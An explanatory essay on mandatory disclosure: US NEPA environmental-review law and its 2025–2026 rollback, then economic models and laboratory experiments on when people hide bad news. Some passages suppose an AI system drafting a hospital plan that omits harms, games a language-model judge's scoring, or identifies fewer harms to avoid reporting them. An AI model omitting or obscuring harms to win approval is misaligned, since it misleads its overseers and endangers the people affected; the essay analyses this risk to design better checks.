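The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed nuclear power stations, came close to treating the environmental statement as paperwork. Under its rules, a statement accompanied each application, but the boards that held the licensing hearings did not have to consider environmental questions unless a party or the Commission's staff raised them. Opponents of a power station at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged the rules.

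In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the power station's opponents. Judge J. Skelly Wright saw no purpose in giving an environmental impact statement to a board that was free to ignore it. The ruling required the Commission to weigh environmental costs on its own initiative at every important stage, rather than wait for someone to object. Courts would reverse a decision if the agency had not weighed these costs, but they would rarely overturn the balance it struck. The Commission rewrote its rules, and the power station began operating a few years later.

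NEPA contains no clause that lets anyone sue. Challengers instead rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies must act, as Sankar (2026) explains in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA*. A court then decides whether the agency acted arbitrarily or broke the law. Sankar has litigated these cases for the Justice Department and now works for Earthjustice, which brings them on behalf of environmental groups.

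### From proposal to decision

In 1978 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) issued regulations that set out a procedure for meeting the National Environmental Policy Act's requirement to prepare environmental impact statements. Federal agencies followed that procedure, with amendments, until 2025.

The agency first decided how much review the pipeline needed. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine trail repair, and requires no further study unless something unusual about the site calls for it. If no exclusion applied and the agency was unsure whether the effects would be significant, it wrote an environmental assessment, a shorter study that ended in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to write a full EIS.

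For a full EIS, the agency published a notice and asked other agencies and the public which subjects the statement should cover. This step, called scoping, let outsiders add subjects. An angler might know of a spawning ground on the route that neither the company nor the agency had considered.

The agency then compared the proposal with its alternatives. The regulations described this comparison as the heart of the statement. For the pipeline, the alternatives might have included a longer route around the forest and no pipeline at all. A reader who sees only the preferred route can't tell whether its harms were avoidable.

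The agency published the comparison in a draft EIS and normally gave the public at least 45 days to comment. In the final EIS, it had to respond to substantive comments by changing the proposal, correcting its analysis or explaining why a comment did not justify a change. It also had to discuss responsible opposing views that the draft had neglected. It then had to wait at least 30 days before issuing a record of decision, which named the alternative that was best for the environment and stated whether the agency had adopted all practicable means of avoiding harm.

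The duty to respond to comments was a remedy for pure omissions. If the draft didn't mention the spawning ground, the angler could raise it, and the agency then had to address it. In the hospital case, a nurse at the closing clinic could have raised the lack of night care in the same way. A language-model judge that reads only the plan doesn't receive comments from people like the angler or the nurse.

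The remedy generally depends on someone raising the flaw in time. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court held that challengers had forfeited an objection about alternatives because they had not raised it during the comment period. The Court added that the agency still has the main responsibility for complying, and that some flaws may be so obvious that nobody needs to point them out.

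### The unlikely catastrophe

Agencies found it hardest to decide what to write about disasters that would probably never happen. CEQ's 1978 regulations addressed this with a rule about missing information. An agency had to obtain any missing information that was important to its decision, unless the cost was exorbitant or nobody knew how to get it. If the agency went ahead without the information, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how likely the worst case was.

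In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied the rule to a planned oil port at Galveston, Texas. The court required the Army Corps of Engineers to analyse the loss of a supertanker's entire cargo in Galveston Bay, even though the Corps considered such an accident very unlikely.

The rule dealt with an excuse that any proposer could use, namely that nobody can say how likely the disaster is. But it did not tell the agency where to stop. Someone could always add a hurricane to the tanker spill, or a second tanker. CEQ came to believe that the rule produced endless speculation, and in 1986 it replaced the worst-case analysis with four requirements. An agency that could not obtain the information had to

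1. state that the information was incomplete or unavailable,
2. explain how it was relevant to reasonably foreseeable significant harm,
3. summarise the existing credible scientific evidence, and
4. evaluate the harm using methods that scientists generally accept.

CEQ still counted catastrophic consequences as "reasonably foreseeable" harm "even if their probability of occurrence is low", provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it was not pure conjecture. The tanker spill would probably still qualify, since tankers had sunk before and engineers could model where the oil would go.

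The 1986 rule is better for readers who have to use the document, because it separates remote dangers supported by evidence from frightening speculation. But it favours the proposer when a danger is new and unstudied. Even then, the first requirement made the agency admit to readers that it didn't know.

The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). A company wanted to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, in a national forest in Washington State, near the winter range of a large herd of mule deer. The state's game department warned that the herd could shrink by more than half. An appeals court ruled against the Forest Service, partly because its EIS contained no worst-case analysis of the effect on the deer.

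The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It held that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis and that CEQ had good reasons for changing its rule. The Forest Service also did not need a complete plan for reducing the harm, but it had to discuss possible measures in enough detail to show that it had evaluated them fairly. The Court wrote that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Forest Service could have approved the resort without violating NEPA even if it expected to lose the entire deer herd, as long as it disclosed this.

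### When several actions count as one project

A proposer can make a large harm look small by dividing the project and reviewing each part alone, a practice called *segmentation*. The Supreme Court set the first limits on it in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). The Sierra Club wanted the Department of the Interior to write one EIS for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The Court refused to require one because the department had plans for individual mines and for the nation but no proposal for the region. But it held that an agency must consider proposals together when they are pending at the same time and would have a cumulative effect on a region.

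*Kleppe* protects against splitting an existing proposal, but it does little about a second phase that nobody has formally proposed. CEQ's 1978 regulations went further by requiring a single EIS for "connected actions". Two actions were connected if one automatically triggered the other, if one could not proceed without the other, or if they were interdependent parts of a larger action that justified them.

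*Thomas v. Peterson* (1985) applied the test to a logging road in Idaho, which the Forest Service had approved without studying the timber sales that the road would serve. Loggers needed the road to reach the timber, and the Forest Service had no other reason to build it, so the federal appeals court required the agency to study the road and the sales together. Courts often apply the same test by asking whether each part has "independent utility", meaning that it would be worth building even if the other never were. A bypass that relieves traffic in one town would pass even if the state later extended it, but a bridge that leads only to an unbuilt highway would not.

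### What happens when a statement is wrong

When a challenger won a NEPA case, the court traditionally set aside the approval and sent it back to the agency, which had to correct the EIS and decide again. The court could also order work to stop if the challenger met the usual conditions for an injunction. After correcting the EIS, the agency could approve the same project. A winning challenger doesn't receive compensation.

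NEPA doesn't make anyone liable for damages when a forecast turns out to be wrong. If an EIS predicts that a new road won't affect local wells and the wells run dry, their owners have no claim for damages under NEPA. Section 11 of the Securities Act at least lets investors recover their losses if the company left out a required material fact. NEPA doesn't make any gatekeeper liable either.

The main penalty was therefore delay. Suppose a pipeline company loses $50 million for each year of delay, and there is a 20% chance that a court will suspend its approval for two years. The expected cost is 0.20 × $100 million = $20 million. If a further $5 million study would cut that chance to 10%, it would reduce the expected cost by $10 million, so it would be worth paying for even if it only made the EIS harder to attack in court and gave readers no useful information. This calculation leaves out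 the time the study takes, which costs the company money even if nobody sues.

### Page limits, deadlines and sponsors as authors

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 limits an environmental impact statement (EIS) to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of extraordinary complexity, and an environmental assessment to 75 pages, not counting appendices and citations. An agency normally has two years to finish an EIS and one year to finish an assessment. If the agency misses the deadline, the project sponsor can go to court.

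The same amendments required agencies to develop procedures for sponsors to write the documents themselves. The agency must supervise the work, evaluate the result independently and take responsibility for it. CEQ's 1978 regulations had required a contractor who prepared an EIS to declare that it had no financial interest in the outcome. A sponsor has such an interest, so much now depends on how carefully the agency checks the draft.

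### Seven County and the effects of other projects

The Supreme Court narrowed what an environmental impact statement (EIS) must cover in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (May 2025). The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates railways, had approved an 88-mile line to carry oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The board's EIS ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court threw out both the EIS and the approval because it wanted more analysis of the extra drilling upstream and extra refining downstream that the railway would foreseeably cause.

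All eight participating justices disagreed with the appeals court, as ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) recounts. Five of them joined an opinion that requires courts to give agencies substantial deference on what an EIS covers. An agency that has addressed the effects of its own project may decline to analyse other projects that are separate in time or place. The other three justices agreed with the result in a separate opinion, on the narrower ground that the Board had no power to reject the railway over what people did with the oil.

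The majority also doubted that every defect in an EIS should undo an approval, particularly when a better EIS would probably not have changed the agency's decision. The National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026) quotes the majority's description of NEPA as "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

If the health authority's form followed *Seven County*, the AI system would still have to report the loss of night care, because the merger itself causes it. It might not have to report that a private bus company would then cancel its evening service to the town. Such a limit keeps a form manageable, but it leaves out harms that result from the combined decisions of several bodies.

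### The end of the government-wide regulations

CEQ's regulations got their binding force from a 1977 executive order by President Carter. In November 2024, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that CEQ had no authority to issue binding rules. President Trump revoked Carter's order on January 20, 2025. CEQ withdrew its regulations effective April 11, 2025, and confirmed the withdrawal in a final rule on January 8, 2026. CEQ's chair, Katherine Scarlett, said that "NEPA's regulatory reign of terror has ended", according to the Associated Press's *White House completes plan to curb bedrock environmental law* (2026).

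The statute still requires the same five subjects, but much of the classic procedure had existed only in the regulations, including the duty to respond to public comments, the definition of connected actions and the 1986 rule on missing information. Because *Methow Valley* held that the statute doesn't require a worst-case analysis, no government-wide rule now covers how an agency should treat an unlikely catastrophe. Agencies may keep such rules in their own procedures, and a challenger can still argue that a particular disaster is reasonably foreseeable.

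The Department of the Interior, which manages about a fifth of the country's land, issued its own final rule on February 24, 2026. The rule rescinded over 80% of the department's NEPA regulations and removed the requirement to analyse direct, indirect and cumulative impacts, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* (2026). Most of the department's procedures are now in a handbook, which the department can change more quickly than a regulation.

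The department kept only a few provisions in the regulations, including those on documents written by applicants and contractors. It also kept its categorical exclusions and allowed its bureaus to combine several of them to cover one action made up of smaller ones. It dropped a clause that barred exclusions when the environmental effects were highly controversial, explaining that people had misread it as being about controversial projects. Highly uncertain and potentially significant effects still rule out an exclusion.

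The change has already affected public comment. Gerard (2026), in *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum's DOI*, reports that Interior's Bureau of Land Management stopped releasing certain draft EISs for comment, ending a 46-year practice. The affected projects include a mine in Nevada and oil leasing in Alaska's Cook Inlet. The statute requires an agency to invite comments when it announces an EIS, but at that stage the public has no draft to check for omissions. Two environmental groups sued in December 2025, arguing that NEPA requires a meaningful chance to comment. Gerard expects *Seven County* to make their case difficult.

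### A golf course in two parts

Courts can still stop an agency from dividing a project for environmental review, as a dispute over a public golf course in Washington showed in October 2026. The government planned to replace the three courses at East Potomac with a single championship course. Lowenstein Sandler's *NEPA Deference Under Seven County Has Its Limits* (2026) describes how the government used one categorical exclusion to deposit more than 30,000 cubic yards of soil there and another to approve removing trees. Within 18 hours of telling the court about the tree plan, the government had felled nearly 430 trees. It also removed 200 that the plan had not identified.

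The government argued that *Seven County* required the court to accept its division of the work. The judge disagreed and ordered the work to stop on October 26. She read the case as requiring deference to an agency that draws a reasonable line between projects, but here two agencies controlled all the work, at one place and on a compressed timetable. She also saw less reason to defer to a categorical exclusion, since an agency that uses one hasn't done the detailed analysis that *Seven County* protects. The end of CEQ's regulations did not change her conclusion. The district court's ruling is preliminary and doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that the principle against segmentation can outlast the regulation that defined it.

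Another unsettled question is when NEPA applies at all. *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review* (Waters, 2026) describes a case argued on October 7 about whether renewing a hazardous-waste permit in Guam requires an environmental review.

### The permitting act of December 2026

Congress then changed what a court can do about a violation by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. The Senate approved it 62 to 33 and the House 249 to 176, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026). President Trump signed it on December 3, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

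Beveridge & Diamond's *BAAJA Delivers Long-Awaited Federal Permit Reform* (2026) describes the new limits on how courts can respond to NEPA violations. A court that finds a violation can generally only send the analysis back to the agency, which has up to 180 days to fix it. The approval stays in force and construction can continue. To halt work early in a case, a challenger must show a substantial likelihood that the approval violates another federal law. Under these limits, the golfers who stopped the tree felling with a NEPA argument would have needed an argument based on another federal law.

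Challengers generally have 150 days to sue. If the agency invited comments, they must have raised the issue themselves in a detailed comment, and they must show direct harm. The act also codifies *Seven County*'s deference to agencies. Besides the option of doing nothing, the agency considers only alternatives that fulfil the project's purpose and meet the sponsor's goals. This gives sponsors a reason to define their goals narrowly. If the health authority's stated goal were to merge the clinics, rather than to shorten the queue, an AI system could comply with such a rule without considering any plan that kept both open.

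In the pipeline example, the company no longer faces the two-year suspension or its expected cost of $20 million. It therefore gains nothing under NEPA by paying $5 million for a better study, although it may still want one to defend itself under other laws.

### Delay or a duty without force

Substantial evidence supports the complaint about delay. CEQ found in 2020 that agencies had taken an average of four and a half years to complete an EIS, with a median of three and a half. Supporters of reform also point out that the wait holds up projects that would benefit the environment. Reason's *This Tiny Toad Blocked a Green Energy Project* (2026) cites a geothermal plant at Dixie Valley, Nevada, meant to power 44,000 homes. Its developer began exploring the site in 2007 and received a permit in 2021, but the project's future was still uncertain in March 2026 after environmentalists sued to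 protect a rare toad. The case is weaker evidence of delay caused by NEPA alone than the magazine implies, because the government had also listed the toad as endangered and the project faced other environmental lawsuits.

In City Journal's *If You Want Abundance, You Have to Fix Permitting Law*, a permitting lawyer objects more generally that nobody can know in advance how much environmental study is enough, whereas each line of a tax form requires a factually correct answer. NEPA's five subjects are so broad that an opponent can almost always name something the agency might have studied further. A longer list of narrower questions would meet this objection better than a page limit, which restricts the length of a statement without identifying which issues matter.

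Critics of the recent changes argue that the duty now has little force. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, an analysis of the bill as introduced, Bookbinder (2026) says agencies will put minimal effort into reviews because even a hopeless one can't endanger a project. Sankar adds that a separate part of the act restricts agencies from changing permits they have already issued. An agency that discovered a serious harm while repairing its EIS could therefore be unable to act on it, unless one of the act's exceptions applied.

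The act's incentives also favour speed over completeness. According to Bookbinder, the September version of the bill would have barred the head of an agency that missed its deadlines from travelling more than 25 miles on official business. It contained no comparable penalty for omitting a harm. In *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), he objects to a clause in the November text under which agencies need not consider research published after they announce a review. He sees no purpose in it except to limit adverse information, but a cut-off date also stops each new paper from reopening the analysis. Even so, an agency would not have to consider a study that revealed the project's worst effect a month after the announcement, nearly two years before the EIS is due.

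Some of the critics' points suggest the act changes less than they fear. Bookbinder acknowledges that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a poor EIS, because agencies usually reached the same decision again. He also thinks 150 days is enough time for anyone who took part in the review to decide whether to sue. It is too early to know whether agencies will write worse statements under the act.

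Both complaints concern the same sanction, stopping the project. This was expensive for the sponsor even when the omission was minor, but it was also the main reason to take the EIS seriously. Congress could have borrowed from securities law by letting construction continue and requiring compensation for people harmed by an effect that the EIS concealed. Instead it removed most of the power to stop a project under NEPA and did not replace it with liability.

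## Theory and laboratory tests of when people disclose bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, each showed that under certain conditions a seller who may stay silent but may not lie ends up telling the buyer everything. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it happens because buyers treat silence as bad news. According to *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, the result was surprising at the time because George Akerlof had argued in 1970 that a market can break down when sellers know more than buyers. It also differs from what lawmakers assumed when they wrote the rules on prospectuses and environmental impact statements, which was that proposers keep bad news to themselves unless a law makes them disclose it.

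### Five levels of harm

Suppose a plan's level of harm is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The proposer knows the level and can prove it. The reader wants to estimate the harm correctly, and the proposer wants the estimate to be as low as possible.

If no proposer disclosed anything, the reader would estimate every plan's harm at the average, 2. A proposer whose plan does a harm of 0 or 1 would then do better by proving it. Once those proposers disclose, only harms of 2, 3 and 4 remain among the silent, and the reader's estimate for silence rises to 3. The proposer with a harm of 2 now gains by disclosing too. That raises the estimate to 3.5, so the proposer with a harm of 3 also discloses. Only the worst proposer stays silent, and the reader can infer from the silence that the plan's harm is 4.

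The argument works for any number of harm levels. In any group of silent proposers with different harms, the one with the least harm is below the group's average and so gains by disclosing. Proposers who can follow this reasoning will disclose at once, without waiting for others to go first.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one, and his report can be vague as long as it is true. Vagueness doesn't help him if the buyer assumes the worst. If the hospital plan had stated that "between 0 and 1,200" patients would lose their night care because of the merger, a similarly skeptical reader would have assumed 1,200.

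The buyer's attitude, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", requires knowing when the salesman is withholding something. In another version of the model, the salesman reports the data most favourable to his case and withholds the rest. Suppose he has ten test results and can report only three. A buyer who knows there are ten can infer that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but a buyer who doesn't know about the other seven can't infer anything about them.

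Unravelling therefore depends on four assumptions:

- The proposer can prove the facts and can't get away with lying about them.
- Disclosure is free.
- The reader knows that the proposer has the information.
- The reader treats silence as bad news.

If all four assumptions held, the gap that the Supreme Court left in *Macquarie* would be harmless. Investors would have noticed that the company said nothing about the fuel regulation, assumed the worst and marked down the shares, which would have given the company every reason to discuss it. A ban on false statements would be enough, without the itemised lists in securities law and NEPA. The case for those lists therefore depends on how badly the assumptions fail.

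### Unprovable claims and costly disclosure

Without proof, every proposer would claim a harm of 0, and the claim would be uninformative. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could supply the proof. An AI plan has neither by default. If a plan states that no patient will lose care, a judge that reads only the plan can't tell whether the statement is true, so an honest proposer gains little by making it.

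In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the proof, such as the loss to a company when competitors use the information against it. He found that managers then disclose good news and withhold news below a certain threshold, even when investors are fully rational.

A simple version shows why. Let the harm be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and let disclosure hurt the proposer as much as an extra harm of *c* would. Proposers with a harm below some threshold *t* speak, and the rest stay silent. The reader then estimates the harm of a silent proposer at the midpoint between *t* and 1. A proposer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

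*t* + *c* = (1 + *t*)/2, so *t* = 1 − 2*c*

With a cost of 0.1, every harm above 0.8 stays hidden. With a cost of 0.5 or more, nobody speaks at all.

The reader in this model estimates the harm of a silent proposer's plan at 0.9, which is the correct average for harms between 0.8 and 1. But she can't tell a harm of 0.81 from a harm of 1, so she treats the worst plan the same as one that is only just bad enough to hide.

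A language-model judge could accidentally penalise disclosure in this way. If it deducted a fixed number of marks for mentioning any harm, however small, a proposer who disclosed a modest harm would lose marks and could not reduce the deduction by showing that the harm was modest. A strict page limit has a similar effect, because each disclosed harm takes up space that the proposer could use to describe the plan's benefits.

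### Proposers who may not know

Silence is much weaker evidence of bad news when the proposer might not have the information. In Ronald Dye's model, from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), only some managers have the information, and the rest can't prove that they lack it. An informed manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and pass for an uninformed one.

How much bad news stays hidden depends on how many proposers are informed. Let the harm again be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, let disclosure be free, and let *p* be the probability that a proposer knows the harm. Informed proposers speak if their harm is below *t*. The silent group then consists of

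- uninformed proposers, who make up a share 1 − *p* of all proposers and have an average harm of 1/2, and
- informed proposers with a harm above *t*, who make up a share *p*(1 − *t*) and have an average harm of (1 + *t*)/2.

The reader's estimate for a silent proposer is the weighted average of the two:

estimate = [(1 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *t*)(1 + *t*)/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *t*)] = (1 − *pt*²) / [2(1 − *pt*)]

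A proposer with a harm of exactly *t* is indifferent between speaking and silence, so the estimate must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives *pt*² − 2*t* + 1 = 0. The only solution between 0 and 1 is

*t* = (1 − √(1 − *p*))/*p*

At *p* = 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Proposers who know of a harm above two thirds stay silent. They make up a quarter of all proposers, and another quarter are silent because they know nothing.

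| Proposers who know the harm | Threshold above which they hide it | Silent proposers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.59 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.67 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.76 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 90% |

The last row is the most worrying. Even when the reader is 99% sure that a proposer knows the harm, the worst 9% of harms stay hidden, because silence could still mean that the proposer doesn't know.

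Reducing the cost of disclosure would not stop proposers from withholding bad news in Dye's model, where disclosure is already free. Evidence about what the proposer knew does help. The 1986 rule that made agencies admit to missing information in environmental reviews worked in this direction. An agency that had the information could no longer pass as uninformed by staying silent, and would have had to lie and say the information was missing.

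A developer can often keep a record of what an AI system read. The health authority gave its system the opening hours of every clinic, so the system can't plausibly claim that it never had them. But a system can have the opening hours and never work out that 1,200 people will lose night care, and a reader of the record may not be able to tell whether it made that inference.

Steven Shavell showed in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) that a duty to disclose what one knows also affects how much a proposer tries to find out. If 75% of proposers know the harm and disclosure is voluntary, readers estimate an uninformed proposer's harm at 2/3. Informed proposers can reveal a low harm and hide a high one, so readers' estimates for them have a lower average of 4/9. Learning the harm is therefore worth 2/9 to a proposer, minus the cost of the study.

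Now suppose the law requires every informed proposer to disclose. Readers then know that a silent proposer is uninformed, so their estimate for that proposer is 1/2. Their estimates for informed proposers also average 1/2, because the good and bad news balance out. A proposer who cares only about the reader's estimate therefore gains nothing by paying for a study. Securities law addresses this problem partly through the due diligence defence. A rule that only required an AI system to report the harms it had identified could reward it for identifying fewer.

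### Readers who trust silence

All these models still assume that the reader draws the right conclusion from silence. Suppose instead that six readers in ten take silence to mean nothing in particular and put a silent proposer at the average of 2 on the five-level scale. The other four reason correctly. Proposers with harms of 0, 1 and 2 speak, and those with harms of 3 and 4 stay silent. The four careful readers put the silent ones at 3.5, so the average estimate is

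0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3.5 = 2.6

A proposer whose plan has a harm of 3 therefore gains by saying nothing. There are too few careful readers to force disclosure, and a plan with a harm of 4 passes with readers estimating its harm, on average, at well below 4.

Whether real readers resemble the six or the four is a question for experiments.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested unravelling with a two-player game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. In each round, one player, the sender, learned a secret whole number from 1 to 5. The sender could show the number to the other player, the receiver, or withhold it, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high, so a low number was bad news for the sender.

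The sender always knew the number and could disclose it for free, with proof. The only condition the design did not guarantee was the receiver's scepticism. If receivers had been fully sceptical, senders would have shown every number except perhaps the 1.

Jin and colleagues found that senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. The researchers also asked the players what they expected of each other. Senders' expectations were accurate on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond. But many receivers were not sceptical enough about numbers they hadn't seen. For example, if receivers guess 2.5 on average when they see nothing, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it.

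In two of the main treatments, players switched at random between the roles of sender and receiver, so someone who had just hidden a low number could, a few rounds later, be a receiver whose sender did the same. Playing both roles evidently didn't make everyone suspicious of hidden numbers.

Receivers lacked scepticism when they did not repeatedly learn what the hidden numbers had been. With repeated feedback, disclosure in games like this one eventually moves towards the full disclosure that the theory predicts, according to *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018). Robert Forsythe, Mark Isaac and Thomas Palfrey found something similar in 1989, in experimental auctions where sellers could make buyers bid without seeing the quality of the goods. Over repeated rounds, buyers learned to assume the worst about the goods they couldn't see.

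This makes unravelling more likely in markets where the same people buy the same thing every week, but it helps much less with one-off decisions. An investor may wait years to learn what a prospectus left out, and the readers of an EIS may never learn what it omitted. A language-model judge that scores each plan without memory of earlier ones gets no feedback unless its developers collect the outcomes and use them to retrain or instruct it.

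The reader's task is also harder when a proposer has many facts to choose from. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* points out that the reader then has to draw conclusions from which facts the proposer selected, and that if the reader fails to do so, the proposer can gain by withholding some. Every receiver in the number game knew that there was one hidden number and what values it could take, but the judge of the hospital plan doesn't know how many facts are hidden or what they might be.

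### Truthful reports that are hard to read

The simplest remedy for silence is to require disclosure. Jin and colleagues tried this in their experiments on complex disclosure. Senders had to report their secret number truthfully, this time from 1 to 10, but could make the report more complicated by replacing the number with a string of up to 20 numbers that added up to it. As before, receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when those guesses were high.

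Complexity should unravel for the same reason as silence. If senders with the lowest numbers use complicated reports, a sender with a slightly higher number should report simply to avoid being mistaken for them. In the experiment, senders used strings of five or fewer numbers less than half the time, even in the second half of the session. Otherwise, they mostly used strings of 15 or more.

Senders with an 8, 9 or 10 tended to use short strings, while those with a 1, 2 or 3 tended to use long ones. Senders with numbers in between used long strings about a third of the time. Long strings helped senders with low or middle numbers because receivers then guessed too high.

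Feedback solved the problem in the silence game but not in this one. In the main sessions, both players learned the true number, the sender's choice and the receiver's guess after every round, but complexity persisted.

The researchers have been less certain why receivers guessed as they did. They gave the players a separate arithmetic test to measure how often people add up long strings of numbers wrongly when nobody is trying to mislead them. Arithmetic errors alone could not explain the guesses. The researchers' statistical model could explain them by adding that receivers might be naive about why senders use long strings, or that they might overestimate their own arithmetic and so rely too much on their totals. The 2018 draft used the players' stated beliefs to choose between these explanations, and found that receivers understood that long strings tended to hide bad news but were overconfident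 in their own sums. The published version of *Complex Disclosure*, from 2022, is more cautious and allows for either explanation.

A warning that proposers use complexity to hide things might help a naive reader. An overconfident reader already knows this but believes the tactic won't work on her, so a rule limiting complexity would probably do more good than a warning.

A language model could easily add up 20 numbers, so this particular trick wouldn't work on one. But the more general finding seems relevant. A proposer who must disclose a fact still controls how easy it is to find and use, just as companies do when they file long reports with the SEC.

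### Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest

Some rules make a proposer disclose its motives rather than the harm. A doctor may have to tell patients that a drug company pays her, or a broker that he earns a commission. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe that nearly all conflict-of-interest policies include such disclosure. The equivalent for an AI plan would be to label it so the judge knows that the system that wrote it benefits from approval.

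Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether such disclosures protect the people who receive them. They divided 147 participants recruited at Carnegie Mellon University into estimators and advisers. The estimators guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. The advisers could study the jars more closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and gave the estimators a written suggestion.

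Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, which gave them a reason to exaggerate. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers were told about the conflict.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess by estimators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16 | about $14 |
| High guesses, conflict not disclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
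| High guesses, conflict disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

The jars held about $18 on average. Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by another $4. The estimators became more suspicious, and the gap between the advisers' suggestions and the estimators' guesses grew from roughly $3 to $6, but this did not offset the extra exaggeration.

Estimators who knew about their advisers' conflict of interest earned less than those who didn't, and their advisers earned more. Their average guess happened to be close to the true value, but an average can be accurate even when the individual guesses are worse, since some people trust a biased adviser too much and others too little.

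Cain and colleagues offer two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel morally free to pursue their own interest because the other side has been warned. They may also exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines both mechanisms and reports that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side is a partial remedy.

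The moral explanation presumably depends on having a conscience to soothe, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to apply to an AI system. The strategic explanation assumes much less. If a judge deducted a fixed number of points from every plan with a warning label, a developer who kept the best-scoring draft would tend to keep one whose claims were strong enough to score well despite the deduction.

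Later work qualifies the earlier findings without overturning them. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers also had to worry about their reputation. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition could restrain advisers because clients can leave them. A judge comparing several drafts from one AI system can also choose among them, but the drafts come from the same source and may all omit the same harm.

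Other experiments are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the perverse effects in some experiments, but argue that the favourable results often don't carry over to real life. They say disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain also co-wrote the original study, so he is defending his own finding, but the objection is plausible. People know to distrust an admitted liar, but a doctor with a research grant may be sincere and still biased. A plan can likewise be biased without any intent to deceive, if it omits a harm only because the judge happened to prefer that draft.

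Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. Cain's advisers did not have this option, because the experimenters assigned their incentives. A developer that has to disclose how it rewards a system might likewise choose a reward that looks better when disclosed, and a system that has to list the services it withdraws might look for a plan that withdraws none.

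### What students and secret numbers cannot show

In experiments, proposers with something to hide respond to incentives much as the models predict, and in the silence game they judged their readers accurately. The predictions fail mainly for readers, who trust silence and overrate their ability to see through a complicated report. This is a problem for the theory because it relies on readers' suspicion to force disclosure.

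Some of this failure may occur only in the laboratory. The participants are often university students playing for small sums, and a fund manager who has lost money on a misleading prospectus might be much harder to fool. Professional investors may also set share prices, so that those prices reflect more scepticism than the average shareholder has. The games don't test this effect of professional investors on prices, because each receiver makes her own guess and no market corrects it.

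The games also leave out most of what makes disclosure difficult. In the experiment on complexity, Jin and colleagues gave senders complete information and a single fact to report, with no costs or legal worries, to isolate how each side reasons about the other. Their results therefore can't show how people in practice would be affected by disclosure costs, as in Verrecchia's model, or by doubts about what the sender knows, as in Dye's.

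A secret number has no moral weight either. Hiding a 2 from another student deprives him of a few cents, while leaving out the loss of a night clinic could lead to someone's death. Some people who wouldn't bother to disclose the number would disclose the loss of the clinic, but others would have more reason to hide it because their jobs depend on the project. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is larger.

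Supermarket evidence suggests that the basic failure isn't confined to students. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after US law required nutrition labels in the 1990s. Makers already knew the fat content and could prove it and print it cheaply, so unravelling should have put a label on almost every bottle. Low-fat dressings carried labels, but most of the fattier ones didn't, and fat content varied widely among those without labels. When the law made every maker print the figure, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that many shoppers had not taken a missing label as bad news.

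## Studies of company filings and how companies adapted them

Few studies of company filings provide evidence as direct as the salad dressing study does. Nearly every large US company has had to file for decades, so researchers have few comparable companies that don't file.

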